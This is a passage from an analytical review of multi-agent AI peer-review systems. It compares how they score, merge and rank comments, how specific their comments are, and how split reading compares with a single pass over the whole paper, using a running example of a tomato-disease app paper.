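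Some of the errors in ScholScan came from public reviews of rejected papers. For others, Gemini 2.5 Pro made coordinated edits to sentences in several sections or pages, or changed what a paper said about one of its sources. The edits across sections make ScholScan a more direct test of contradictions between distant sections than a benchmark that rewrites one paragraph. Ten experts checked 3,500 candidates, discarded 1,700 and revised 1,541 of the rest, which suggests that automatically planted errors need a lot of checking.

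The scores are low, but they aren't detection rates. Each answer gets

score = D × √(L × R) × P

- **D** is 1 if the model found the target error and 0 if it didn't.
- **L** measures how well the model located the evidence, with a penalty for citing irrelevant passages.
- **R** is the square of the share of the expected reasoning steps that the model completed, counted from the start.
- **P** falls as the model lists more unrelated errors.

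Suppose a model finds the mismatch in the tomato paper, cites both relevant passages and one irrelevant one, completes three of four reasoning steps, and lists two unrelated errors. Then L is 0.71, R is 0.56 and P is 0.81, for a score of about 51 out of 100. With five unrelated errors instead of two, P would be about 0.04 and the score would fall to 2. An ordinary review with a dozen comments would therefore score close to zero, even if one of them identified the mismatch.

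The best average was 30.3, from Gemini 2.5 Pro reading extracted text. GPT-5 scored 22.5 in the same setting. Models that reason before answering did much better. The reasoning version of Qwen3 scored 17.4, compared with 1.7 for the ordinary version. Samsonau, by contrast, found that contradiction detection in sciwrite-lint needed only minimal reasoning. The tasks and models differ, but it makes sense that a model would need less reasoning to answer a narrow question about a known kind of conflict than to work out what to compare in a whole paper.

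Li and colleagues also tried eight systems that retrieve passages relevant to a question before the model answers, but none significantly improved the results. This is unsurprising if the question doesn't name the error, since the system then has little to match against the paper.

Conflicts involving figures are also difficult to catch. GPT-5's score fell to 19.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 15.6 when they read page images instead of extracted text. Extracted text is easier for most models to use, but it can scramble formulas and tables, and it leaves out figures, so a text-only reviewer can't notice that a graph shows a decrease where the results section describes an increase.

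Li and colleagues' results for errors in calculations and formulas are mixed, although they say that images worked better than text. Of the nine models they tried both ways, four did better with images, three did better with text and two tied. GPT-5 scored 13.8 with images and 4.7 with text, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.6 with images and 10.3 with text.

In the sciwrite-lint program, a vision model describes each figure, and the text model receives the descriptions along with the paper. This allows a small text model to compare a figure with a distant paragraph, but the description, like any summary, can omit important details. If the description is "a bar chart of accuracy by tomato variety" and omits the heights of the bars, the text model can't detect that one of them disagrees with the table. The AAAI-26 system avoided this step because its model had the PDF and could examine the chart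 directly.

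## How the comments are merged

The merging step combines several agents' comments into one review, so authors will learn about the shared tomato plants only if this step keeps that comment. Merging can drop a fault even when an agent has described it correctly, a loss that Xu and colleagues count as aggregator noise.

### Five operations on three comments

Suppose three agents return these comments on the tomato paper:

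- **Agent A:** Photographs of the same plant are in both the training set and the test set.
- **Agent B:** The app may be less accurate on new plants than the abstract claims.
- **Agent C:** The authors never say how many photographs they used.

Comments A and B describe the same fault, but A gives its cause and B gives its effect. Comment C is wrong. The methods section gives the number as 4,000, but the agent that wrote comment C had only the appendix.

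| Operation | Result | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Join the lists | Three comments | Repeats and false complaints stay in |
| Remove duplicates | A and B become one comment | The new comment keeps B's vague wording and loses A's evidence |
| Check against the paper | C goes | C stays because the checker missed the number |
| Rank by severity | The shared plants come first | A spelling mistake comes first |
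| Rewrite as one review | One paragraph on the shared plants | The model drops a point to save space |

A and B share almost no words, so a program that compared wording would keep both. The order of merging and checking also matters. If a fourth agent had noticed that the methods and results give different numbers of photographs, the system might merge that comment with C, since both concern the photograph count. A later check that rejected C could then discard the comment about the contradiction too.

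Some merging steps can't check the comments against the paper. In the simplest baseline that D'Arcy and colleagues built, the last call receives only the lists of comments and an instruction to merge or delete duplicates, so it can't detect that C is false. The merging agent in *ReviewGrounder* (2026) does get the paper, along with a draft review and the evidence that other agents have gathered. In one stage, it has to correct factual errors, tie each criticism to a passage, turn the criticisms into practical suggestions and balance the whole review. If overloaded prompts are a reason to split the work, giving one agent all these tasks may bring the same problem back.

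### MARG's refinement stage

After joining the lists from its three groups, MARG gives each comment to a new group, whose leader must make sure the comment is clear, specific and valid. A comment is invalid if, for example, the paper already contains the suggested addition. The leader returns one comment, several if the original mixed different suggestions, or none if it was invalid. D'Arcy and colleagues made this a separate stage because the agents were poor at correcting themselves while drafting.

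Each group works on a single comment, so it can't detect when another comment makes the same point. A and B would go to different groups, which would probably improve the wording of both but remove neither.

D'Arcy and colleagues compared MARG's comments with human reviews of 30 papers, with and without this stage:

| | Without refinement | With refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 11.92% | 15.84% |
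| Precision | 3.32% | 4.41% |
| Comments per paper | 18.3 | 19.8 |

Recall rose by a third while the list grew by only 8%, and precision also rose, so the extra comments can't explain the improvement. But refinement may not have found many new faults, because a comment counted as a match only if it was at least as specific as the human one. Rewriting a vague comment about the same fault could therefore turn it into a match.

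The list grew because refinement split comments more often than it removed them. One of the team read the refinement log for one random comment from each of the 30 papers, and spent 5 to 15 minutes checking the comment against the paper. In 14 cases (47%), the system failed to remove an invalid comment:

- In five, the text that the agents had already answered the comment, and they missed it.
- In four, the answer was in a figure, a table or a passage that the program had failed to extract from the PDF.
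- In five, the comment was trivial or made no sense for that paper.

The system correctly removed one comment, the only one it removed in the whole sample. A current model that can see figures and tables might have avoided some of the four extraction failures. The other ten needed better reading or better judgement.

In nine of the 30 cases, the leader revised an invalid comment instead of deleting it. In the MiniImagenet discussion, for example, the workers found the details requested in the comment, and the leader wrote that the comment "is not valid and should be removed". The leader then asked the authors, in a new comment, to gather the scattered details into one section.

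That was a reasonable suggestion, but the leader often doesn't ask the workers whether a revised comment is valid. Given comment C, it might learn about the 4,000 photographs and then replace the false complaint with a nitpick, asking the authors to state the number more prominently.

D'Arcy and colleagues don't explain why the leader tends to rewrite comments rather than delete them. The instructions may encourage this, since a rewrite can make a comment clear, specific and valid, whereas deleting it leaves the leader with nothing to return. An easy test would be to ask the leader for "keep" or "delete" before any rewriting.

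### Choosing a checker

A model may check its own work better without the history of producing it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that a model reviewed finished work better in a fresh session than by reviewing it twice in the session that produced it. A second review in the same session was not clearly better than the first (p = 0.11). The fresh-session and same-session conditions also differed in the language of the review, which may explain some of the difference between them. MARG's refinement groups start with fresh histories and still keep most invalid comments, so a fresh history is evidently not enough to filter them out.

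Checkers can also reject too much. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a system in which one model answers questions and a reviewer can send the answers back. When the model reviewed its own answers, it caught the most errors but also rejected 35% of the correct ones, and accuracy didn't rise significantly. A reviewer from a different model family caught fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review.

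The model that wrote the answers gave the same answer again after 15 of the 18 false rejections, which limited the damage. If a merging step deletes every comment the checker rejects, each false rejection removes a valid comment.

Fixed rules can make part of the decision. *FactReview* (2026) describes a reviewer that gathers evidence on each claim in a paper, then uses a program to assign the claim a status. When a language model assigned the status instead, the system's rate of false support rose from 6.8% to 12.4%, and the share of known issues it found fell from 76.4% to 71.3%.

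An added check can seem more effective than it is. In *AstroReview* (2025), a system for judging telescope proposals, merging several reviews barely improved accuracy on good proposals because the merged review often departed from the individual ones. Adding a final verification stage gave the best accuracy on good proposals, but the system was then right about only 46% of the bad ones, which is worse than guessing. The paper attributes the low accuracy on bad proposals to their being artificial and keeping some appealing features. The same results would also occur if the system had only become more likely to approve proposals.

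A system that can check only some comments should start with those about mathematics. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel judged AI reviewers' complaints about papers with no planted errors. For the strongest models, the panel rejected 30% of the complaints about mathematics in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers, but only 3% of general complaints. Half of all the false complaints were about mathematics.

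### Findings missing from the AAAI-26 reviews

In the AAAI-26 system, the significance stage caught 82 of the 154 planted significance errors, and the final review caught 69. The final review did better than the matching stage on the other four types of error.

The loss of 13 is a net figure. The final review could also draw on significance errors that other stages had caught, so more than 13 of the significance stage's findings may have disappeared.

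The errors could have disappeared in any of the three later steps (drafting, self-critique and revision). Biswas and colleagues report scores only for the five stages and the final review. Scoring the drafts as well would show whether the errors disappeared during drafting or later.

The self-critique is a plausible cause, because it flags claims in the draft that seem unsupported when checked against the paper. The significance stage's evidence often comes from the web. If that stage reports that the tomato paper omits a better app from another laboratory, a check against the tomato paper will find nothing to support the complaint. Criticism of an equation doesn't have this problem, because the equation is in the paper.

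Some of the omissions may have been justified, since the people who checked a sample of the planted errors accepted fewer than half of the significance errors. But they accepted just as few of the presentation errors, and the final review reported more of those than the presentation stage did.

*ProReviewer* (2026) found the same kind of loss in a different system, which keeps a log as it investigates a paper. In a test on 115 papers with one planted error each, the system reported 27% of the errors, more than any system it was compared with. Most of its failures were errors it simply missed, such as inconsistent numbers, but in some cases it identified the error in its log and left it out of the final review.

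### From 247 comments to 68

OpenAIReview's final call is supposed to drop duplicates and merge comments about the same issue. In Tan's test, it cut the comments from 247 to 68, which reduced the matches with the 52 reference comments from 23 (44.2%) to 13 (25.0%).

Removing only duplicates should have lost few matches or none, so the call must have dropped some distinct points or merged them into comments too general for the judge to recognise. The merge also reduced the number of places with a comment from 45 to 36, out of the 52 that the reference comments pointed to. Part of that drop may be harmless, since a comment that combines three others may quote only one of the three passages.

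The reference comments came from another AI tool, so some of the ten lost matches may not have mattered much. The merge saves the reader time but not money, since both versions cost about the same. ChicagoHAI's package has an optional "progressive_full" setting that returns every comment from before the merge.

### Long lists and short ones

*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) compared AI comments with human reviews of 20 computer architecture papers, after grouping the AI comments that repeated each other. The AI raised 139 of the 145 major concerns raised by the human reviewers. It also made between 4 and 54 comments per paper that matched no human concern. The papers on which it recovered more of the human comments tended to have more of these unmatched comments.

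Shortening the list of comments doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In the audit of AI reviewers, GPT-5.5 made 131 complaints about the machine learning papers, 12 of them false. With a more structured prompt, it made 69 complaints, nine of them false, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%. This resulted from changing the prompt rather than merging comments, but a merging step that cuts comments without checking them could easily have the same effect.

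Comments lost in merging also limit what a system can gain from adding models. In a test by Nguyen and colleagues, six models running under OpenAIReview together caught 83.3% of the planted errors, compared with 71.6% for the best model alone. But that total includes every error that at least one model caught, and the six reviews were never merged into one. A merging step that lost more than 14% of the caught errors would leave the system worse than its best single model. OpenAIReview's own merge lost 43% of its matches in Tan's test.

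Ranking comments by severity can keep the minor ones without burying the serious ones. ChicagoHAI's multi-agent version sorts its findings into major, moderate and minor, so readers can stop where they like. Nguyen and colleagues have some evidence that the numbers of major and moderate comments are related to a paper's quality. Given a highly regarded paper and a poorly regarded one, GPT-5.5 made more moderate comments on the weaker paper 91% of the time and more major comments 78% of the time. The number of minor comments had little to do with quality.

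*PRISM* (2026) proposes a score for the order of the comments. Each valid comment earns w / log₂(p + 1) points, where p is its position in the review and w is 2 for a critical flaw and 1 for a minor one. The score is the total divided by the total for the best possible order. If a review of the tomato paper makes ten valid comments and puts the critical flaw, the shared plants, after nine minor points, it still scores 0.87 out of 1, although many readers would stop before reaching the critical flaw. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a review puts the most important comments first.

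### Putting comments to a vote

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discuss More, Comment Less*, describe a system that is much more willing to delete comments than MARG is. RoundtableReview has six agents with different roles, all running on the same model, and each writes up to three comments. The system then selects among them:

1. Each agent marks the other agents' comments as "agreement", "needs-improvement" or "disagreement". It must disagree with at least three.
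2. The system discards any comment that three or more of the other five agents oppose.
3. The agent that wrote a surviving comment keeps, revises or withdraws it.
4. The other five vote for or against it, and some votes count for more than others.
5. A separate "chair" merges duplicates, ranks what is left and writes three to six recommendations.

MARG tends not to delete comments, and requiring agents to disagree is a crude way to fix this. An agent must oppose three comments even when all of them are sound, and a vote can remove a comment about a fault that only one specialist understands.

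The weights seem to matter less than the design suggests. For example, an academic expert's vote counts for 1.8 and an industry manager's for 0.9, but under the published weights a comment still needs three of the five votes in nearly every combination, just as it would without weights. One exception is a comment from the cross-domain researcher, which the academic expert and the strategic leader can pass against the other three by 3.15 to 3.09.

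Zhou and colleagues report a modest drop in quality without the weights. Since the weights rarely change which comments pass, the drop probably comes from the chair's ranking, which uses the weighted scores, or from chance variation between runs.

The reviews were tested by having two AI writing systems revise 40 machine-written papers in response to the comments. RoundtableReview made about four comments per paper, while a single model made 15 to 18. With one writing system, two of three AI judges preferred the papers revised after RoundtableReview's comments. With the other, two preferred those revised after the single model's comments, and the third was evenly split. Three human judges favoured RoundtableReview on a sample of six papers, but their agreement was barely above chance.

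Four well-chosen comments may therefore be about as useful for revising a paper as 15 or more. The test doesn't measure how many real faults the vote threw out, because a judge who compares two revised papers may not notice an error that remains in both. *To Err Is Human* (2025) checked every issue that an AI tool had raised in a sample of 60 published papers, to count the false ones, and separately planted six mistakes in each altered copy of several papers, to count how many the tool missed. Making the same two counts on the comments before and after a vote would show how many false complaints the vote removed and how many real faults it lost.

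## Whether the comments become more specific

A comment can identify the right fault, survive the merging step and still be too vague to help. Both of these comments concern the shared tomato plants:

- **Generic:** The authors should describe their evaluation in more detail and show that the results generalise to new data.
- **Specific:** Photographs of the same plant are in both the training set and the test set, so the accuracy in the abstract may be too high. The authors should divide the photographs by plant and test the app again.

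When D'Arcy and colleagues asked people to rate MARG's comments, they defined a comment as specific if its suggestion is particular to the paper, and generic if it could apply to many papers. The first comment is generic by this definition because it could apply to thousands of papers.

Specificity is different from length, accuracy and usefulness. The generic comment could be a page long and still not mention tomatoes. "The authors photographed every plant under the same lamp" is specific, but wrong if they worked outdoors. A comment that one figure's caption misspells "tomato" may be specific and accurate but not very useful.

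### Nine researchers rate MARG

D'Arcy's team recruited nine volunteers from a large research organisation, all of whom worked on language processing or human-computer interaction. Each uploaded a paper and received reviews from three systems that ran on GPT-4:

- **MARG**, with its three specialised groups and refinement stage.
- **The single pass** that Liang and colleagues designed, which cuts off long papers.
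- **Separate chunks**, the baseline with a one-line prompt and no communication between chunks.

The volunteers saw the reviews in random order, with no sign of which system had written them. They rated each comment's specificity and accuracy, then rated it good, neutral or bad overall. A good comment was one they would want to see in a review.

| | MARG | Single pass | Separate chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
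| Comments per paper | 17.1 | 3.9 | 16.1 |
| Good | 3.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Neutral | 5.3 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Bad | 8.1 | 2.7 | 10.2 |
| Share rated bad | 47% | 69% | 63% |
| Share rated specific | 71% | 40% | About 40% |

With so few participants, the gap between 71% and 40% could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The evidence is stronger for the top rating, "very specific", which MARG's comments received more than three times as often as those of either baseline (p = 0.002).

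MARG also produced more good comments per paper. Its lead over the single pass is statistically clear (p = 0.003), but the single pass wrote only about four comments, so it had few chances to produce good ones. MARG's lead over separate chunks, 3.7 good comments to 1.7, is the "2.2x improvement" in the paper's abstract and is less certain (p = 0.09).

Almost half of MARG's comments were bad, more than two for every good one. D'Arcy and colleagues think this is acceptable because people can easily ignore a bad comment. The volunteers seem to have been less tolerant. Six of the nine called MARG's review "way too long", and the other three said the length was right. Seven thought the single-pass review was too short. The separate-chunks baseline produced nearly as many comments as MARG, but they were much shorter, and four volunteers thought its review was the right length.

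On a five-point scale for helpfulness, the nine volunteers rated MARG's reviews an average of one point higher, and five of them rated them two or three points higher. If both figures refer to the same comparison, those five account for at least ten points, but an average of one point across nine volunteers gives a total of only nine. The other four must therefore have rated MARG's reviews lower on average.

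### Do people prefer specific comments?

Among the accurate comments, the volunteers rated 57% of the specific ones as good, compared with 19% of the generic ones. They rated no comment with a major inaccuracy as good, however specific it was, and rated 97% of such comments as bad.

D'Arcy and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the ratings. Once the model accounted for a comment's specificity and accuracy, knowing which system wrote it did little to predict its rating (p = 0.56 for MARG). People apparently liked MARG's comments because more of them were specific, so a simpler system that wrote equally specific and accurate comments should be rated about as highly.

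Specific comments were also more likely to be accurate. The model may write more precisely when it has better evidence for its point, or people may see a correct comment as more specific than it is. For example, "There is only one baseline, so add more" could apply to many papers, but it seems to show careful reading if the paper really does have only one. The same people gave all the ratings, and someone who likes a comment may be more inclined to call it specific, which may have widened the gap between 57% and 19%.

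### Raising the bar for a match

In the automatic comparison with human reviews, GPT-4 judged how closely each machine comment was related to its likely human match, and whether it was less, equally or more specific. MARG's usual recall score counts a match only if the relatedness is medium or high and the machine comment is at least as specific as the human one.

D'Arcy and colleagues recalculated recall for MARG and the single pass under looser and stricter requirements for a match. The single pass had very high recall when vague matches counted, but its recall fell sharply when the machine comment had to be as specific as the human one. MARG's recall fell relatively little because GPT-4 judged most of its matching comments to be more specific than the human ones.

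The single pass loses so many matches because a vague comment can overlap with many precise ones. In one printed example, a human reviewer asked for more baselines in a paper on fair federated learning and suggested two. The matching machine comment asked for a comparison with "existing methods". GPT-4 rated the two as highly related but the machine comment as less specific, so the match no longer counts once the specificity requirement rises. Four comments like that could cover much of what the human reviewers said and still leave the authors with little idea of what to do.

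Truncation may have contributed, since the model can't refer to details on pages it never received. The single-pass prompt also specified an outline format, which may encourage short, general points. The test doesn't separate these causes.

A comment can also be more specific than a human one and still be generic. In another example, the human reviewer complained that the experiments were not described well enough to reproduce. The machine comment asked for the code and for details of the datasets, training and evaluation. GPT-4 rated it more specific, but it would apply to almost any machine learning paper. MARG writes long comments, so some of its steady recall may come from checklists like this one.

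### Was it the splitting?

The user study gives little evidence that splitting the text alone makes comments more specific. The separate-chunks baseline cut papers into the same chunks as MARG, but its comments were about as generic as those of the single pass. If having less to read at once were enough to make a model's comments more specific, this baseline should have produced more specific comments than the single pass. However, the merging call may have made some of its comments less specific.

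MARG also had messages between agents, expert prompts, about 80 times as many input tokens, and a refinement stage with instructions to make comments specific. The baseline was told only to write feedback in the style of a scientific review. Some of MARG's advantage may therefore come from its instructions to be specific, since the volunteers rated specificity.

D'Arcy and colleagues' single-agent and plain multi-agent systems would have made a better comparison, because their prompts were nearly identical and both encouraged specific comments. The team didn't show the volunteers either system, in order to limit their workload.

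A comment can also look more specific than it is. One of MARG's printed comments lists six methods the authors used as baselines, followed by a request for comparisons with unnamed "other state-of-the-art methods". The same request could be made of any paper. Another comment gives the authors something definite to fix, because it notes that the paper mentions an encoder but not its type or how it learns.

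### The same model with and without division

*TreeReview* (2025) offers a closer test, because it compares several ways of prompting the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its system divides the review into questions:

1. The model starts with broad questions about the paper and breaks them into narrower ones, up to four levels deep.
2. For each of the narrowest questions, the program selects the three most relevant chunks of 1,024 tokens, and the model answers from those.
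3. The model combines the answers to answer the broader questions. If it needs more information, it can add up to two follow-up questions at a time.
4. A final call receives the whole paper and the answers to the broadest questions, and writes the review.

For the tomato paper, a question about how the authors chose their test photographs should retrieve the part of the methods that contains the sentence about the shared plants. The model would then have that sentence in its context when it answered.

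The team measured specificity with ITF-IDF, a formula that gives higher scores to comments with more diverse and unusual content. The table shows the results for 80 papers, along with the share of each system's comments that matched a human comment.

| System | ITF-IDF | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| MARG without refinement | 5.37 | 6.0% |
| TreeReview | 4.62 | 32.1% |
| Single prompt asking for weaknesses | 4.48 | 9.5% |
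| MARG | 4.22 | 13.4% |
| TreeReview without follow-up questions | 4.01 | 26.1% |
| TreeReview without the question tree | 3.76 | 13.5% |
| Liang and colleagues' single pass | 3.45 | 22.7% |

Dividing the work into questions raised TreeReview's score from 3.76 to 4.62. But another single prompt scored 4.48, so different wording alone could produce most of that gain.

ITF-IDF also gives counterintuitive results for MARG. Refinement is supposed to make the comments more specific, but it lowered the score from 5.37 to 4.22. The highest score went to the system whose comments matched human reviews least often. A list of strange, irrelevant complaints would presumably score well too, so ITF-IDF alone is weak evidence of whether comments are usefully specific.

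A language model also rated TreeReview's full reviews 12% higher for specificity than the best baseline's. Five experienced reviewers compared its comments with MARG's on 20 papers and preferred TreeReview's 57.5% of the time. Two reviewers judged each pair, so this is about 23 of 40 judgements, which is not far from an even split.

*ProReviewer* uses one agent that reads a section or table at a time and decides where to look next. The agent logs claims, open questions and notes, and every strength or weakness in the review must cite a log entry. Language models scored the reviews for grounding, meaning how well a comment shows where in the paper the problem arises. Grounding differs slightly from specificity, but a well-grounded comment is hard to reuse on another paper.

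Grounding fell from 0.64 to 0.52, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the team replaced the step-by-step reading with a single pass but kept the log. It fell from 0.64 to 0.26 when they kept the steps but replaced the log with free-form reasoning. Reading in pieces seems to help, but keeping an organised record of what the agent has read matters more. These figures come from a small model that the team trained partly to produce well-grounded reviews, so the same changes might have less effect on a larger model.

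The team also tried the method on a much larger Qwen model without any special training. ProReviewer scored 0.71 for grounding and TreeReview 0.66, while two systems that don't collect evidence passage by passage, AgentReview and the reviewer from AI Scientist v2, scored 0.46 and 0.44. This suggests that going through a paper piece by piece can make comments more specific if the system keeps track of where each point came from. It doesn't show that the pieces need to go to different agents, since ProReviewer uses only one.

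### Counting references to the paper

Another way to estimate specificity is to count how often a review refers to a numbered figure, table, section or equation. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) did this in *PRAIB* for reviews of 1,000 machine learning papers. Each model wrote its review from a single prompt.

GPT-5 averaged 2.47 references to the paper per review, and human reviewers averaged 2.26. A small Qwen model averaged 4.96, while DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.84. A single pass can evidently produce at least as many references as a person does. But GPT-5's reviews were almost three times as long as the human ones, so they contained fewer references per word.

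*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports very different numbers for ICLR papers. Its GPT reviews averaged 113 references, its Qwen reviews 28 and its Llama reviews fewer than one. Human reviews averaged 1.3, close to the human figure in the other study, so the counting method probably doesn't explain the difference. The choice of model and prompt must have a very large effect on this measure, so a study of splitting would need to hold both constant.

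The number of references in a comment is only a rough guide to how specific it is. For example, "The evaluation in Section 4 is limited, as Table 2 shows" contains two references but doesn't tell the authors what is wrong. Żurawicki and colleagues compared their reference counts with scores from a model trained to judge how precisely a comment points to the paper, and the correlation for machine reviews was only 0.39.

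### Focus and ratings in Multi-Layered Review

Teo and colleagues used a language model to label each strength and weakness in the reviews with a target, such as the method or the experiments, and an aspect, such as novelty or validity. Comments about the paper in general got the target "Paper".

Multi-Layered Review's comments were labeled general less often than the human reviewers' comments. Among comments on weaknesses, the share labeled general was about the same for GPT-5 mini with a simple prompt as for the human reviewers. Multi-Layered Review also commented more on validity, while the human reviewers paid more attention to clear communication.

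The labels record a comment's topic, not how specific it is. "The experiments are not convincing" has a clear target and aspect, but a referee could write it about any paper. Multi-Layered Review also keeps the main text together, so its results don't show what dividing the text among agents would do.

The researchers who uploaded their own manuscripts rated each section of the review for accuracy and specificity. All the sections averaged at least one point above neutral on both, but the weaknesses were rated the least accurate. Participants agreed with 78% of the items on the system's to-do list, compared with 68% of the weaknesses. They may find a suggestion easier to accept than a criticism. People who found the system more critical tended to find it less helpful, although the correlation was weak (−0.29). The study didn't compare the system with another one, so it doesn't show whether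 the design made the comments more specific.

### PaperMentor's comments

Liu and colleagues compared PaperMentor, their writing tutor, with a baseline that used the same model, GPT-5.2, without the library of writing advice. Fourteen AI researchers, from undergraduates to PhD students, each rated comments on four papers. For each paper, they saw 30 comments from each system, and both sets appeared in the same format.

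| | PaperMentor | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Clear about what to change | 90.6% | 86.5% |
| Concise | 90.0% | 97.3% |

The differences are small but statistically clear. Liu's team designed the test to measure the library's effect, and they credit the library with the improvement. They describe the baseline as direct prompting with otherwise identical prompts, which leaves some doubt about whether it also used twelve agents. Either way, the test doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the paper.

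The participants didn't rate specificity, and a comment can be clear about what to change without being specific to the paper. One of PaperMentor's sample comments is that a paragraph should begin with its main finding instead of a reference to a table. This is good advice for almost any paper, but it looks more specific because the system attaches it to a highlighted sentence and suggests a replacement.

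### What 5,834 survey responses say about the AAAI-26 reviews

The AAAI-26 conference surveyed authors, reviewers and senior committee members about its human reviews and the AI reviews from its staged system. Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses, each about one review. People rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The table shows some of the differences between the average ratings.

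| Statement about the review | Which did better, and by how much |
|---|---|
| Accurately identified technical errors | AI, 0.67 |
| Raised points the respondent had not considered | AI, 0.61 |
| Gave useful suggestions on presentation | AI, 0.54 |
| Gave useful suggestions on research design | AI, 0.49 |
| Was thorough | AI, 0.48 |
| Overemphasised minor issues | Human, 0.38 |
| Made technical errors itself | Human, 0.22 |
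| Gave wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human, 0.11 |

None of the survey's statements mentions specificity. A review would probably need some specific comments to do well on technical errors or research design, but that is an inference. The survey also included no reviews from a single prompt, so it can't show whether the separate stages improved the comments.

The averages for AI and human reviews also come from different mixes of people. Authors provided 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. Some had just had their papers rejected and may have resented the human reviews for it, whereas the AI reviews carried no score or recommendation. The differences were larger among authors than among reviewers and committee members, which fits this explanation. But resentment can't fully explain the differences, because authors whose papers were accepted also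 rated the AI reviews as more thorough. Taking part was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

In 320 written responses, the most common praise was that the AI reviews turned criticisms into revisions the authors could make. The most common complaint was that the reviews judged novelty and importance poorly. Others said they were too long or overemphasized minor issues. One author was pleased with a specific comment questioning how the paper counted retained tokens, but thought the review leaned towards exhaustive checklists, with too little judgement about which problems mattered most.

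## Split reading compared with one pass over the whole paper

Reading the 22,000-token tomato paper in one call costs about 22 cents at GPT-6 Astra's standard price. A system that divides the reading has to outperform that call by enough to justify its extra cost. Several teams have compared the two approaches, but each test leaves something out.

### What a fair comparison needs

Split reading and the single pass should use the same model, since a better model can easily hide the effect of a worse design. Both should get the full text, because a single pass that loses half the paper to truncation will miss the errors in that half whether or not splitting helps. They should also get a similar amount of computation.

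A fair test also has to count false comments. Suppose the tomato paper has ten faults. A single pass writes eight comments and finds four of the faults, while a split system writes 40 comments and finds six. Recall rises from 40% to 60%, but the authors have 34 other comments to read instead of four.

It is hard to give a single agent and a multi-agent system equal computation. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) caps the total amount the agents write in each trial, including hidden reasoning and messages to each other. It contrasts this with an earlier study that matched only the average number of reasoning tokens and the maximum number of rounds. In that study, the single agent took 7.2 turns on average and the multi-agent system took 27.7.

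Even the stricter rule counts only the tokens that agents write. MARG reads about 24 tokens for every token it writes, so a fair budget for reviewing would have to count both.

One way to keep a system from scoring higher just by making more comments is to limit how many it can make. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had three models review 82 papers, with at most five criticisms per review, the most significant first. All three models received the same prompt, which included a warning that domain experts would check the claims. A limit like this tests whether a reviewer can pick out the important faults. It would hide any advantage that split reading has in finding small ones, so a thorough comparison would include tests with and without the limit.

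### Why a single pass misses errors

One possible reason is length. In the 2026 comparison of 26 models, the median model lost accuracy between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and Duan and colleagues found losses between 4,000 and 16,000. The tomato paper's length falls between those ranges, so a current model probably loses some accuracy when it reads the whole paper at once.

Together AI's *Plan, divide, and conquer* (2026), which summarizes the study by Xu and colleagues, makes a much stronger case for splitting, arguing that models get "overwhelmed" as inputs grow. But the single-pass model in its charts is GPT-4o, which is now old. The post also says that one model should read everything when a clue on page 1 connects to page 100.

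A single pass may also stop too soon. Nguyen and colleagues had models review the first ten pages of conference papers. On the less well-regarded papers, GPT-5.5 wrote an average of 7.25 comments in a single pass and 22.15 when OpenAIReview took it through the text passage by passage. (Their discussion gives a wider gap, 3.7 against 19, but that sets DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a single pass against GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview.)

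The two explanations call for different remedies. If length is the problem, giving the model less text should help. If the model stops after seven comments regardless of length, asking for 20 or running it again might work as well as splitting the paper.

### MARG on 30 papers

D'Arcy and colleagues compared MARG and its baselines with human reviews of 30 papers. To find matching comments, GPT-4 went through each pair of reviews five times, with the comments in a different order each time. The program kept any match that appeared in at least two passes, and GPT-4 then judged each matched pair of comments separately.

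| System | Recall | Precision | Comments per paper | Input tokens per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate chunks, one-line prompt | 7.43% | 1.40% | 19.7 | 15,532 |
| Separate chunks, detailed prompt | 10.62% | 4.61% | 11.6 | 54,914 |
| Communicating agents, nearly the same detailed prompt | 8.49% | 5.34% | 8.5 | 134,860 |
| MARG with specialised groups | 15.84% | 4.41% | 19.8 | 1,236,344 |
| Single pass on a truncated paper | 9.67% | 9.96% | 4.0 | 7,398 |
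| Human reviewer | 9.42% | 12.00% | 4.7 | |

The second and third rows come closest to isolating the effect of communication, which seems to have helped very little on its own. Agents that could talk to each other had lower recall than calls that read their chunks independently, and they used about two and a half times as many input tokens. They also wrote fewer comments, and each comment was only slightly more likely to match.

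The specialised version had much higher recall. D'Arcy and colleagues also scored its three groups separately: 4.36% for experiments, 3.25% for clarity and 8.88% for impact. These add up to 16.49%, barely more than the whole system's 15.84%, so the groups must have matched almost entirely different human comments. This supports splitting by concern.

The impact group reached 8.88% recall with 8.8 comments, while the plain communicating agents reached 8.49% with 8.5. Specialisation seems to have helped MARG more by letting it produce additional comments without repetition than by improving the average comment. The truncated single pass had the best recall for the number of comments it made, with nearly 10% from four.

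None of MARG's baselines read the whole paper at once. Two worked on separate chunks and the third cut off long papers, because these didn't fit in GPT-4's context window. So we can't tell from the results whether MARG would beat a single pass over the full text. A single-pass baseline would be easy to add with a current model.

### Four ways of reading with Claude Opus 4.5

Tan's comparison includes a single pass. It uses four papers, from genetics, information theory, economics and neuroscience, and 52 reference comments written by Refine, the other AI reviewing tool. Claude Opus 4.5 did all the reading. A judge model decided whether the system had raised the same issue as each Refine comment. A second, looser measure required only that the system had commented on the same place in the paper.

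| Method | Total comments | Same issue | Same place | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 23 | 0% | 23.1% | About $0.30 |
| Passages with their neighbours ("local") | 211 | 15.4% | 50.0% | About $1 |
| Passages with a running summary ("progressive") | 68 | 25.0% | 69.2% | About $4 |
| The same, before merging | 247 | 44.2% | 86.5% | About $4 |

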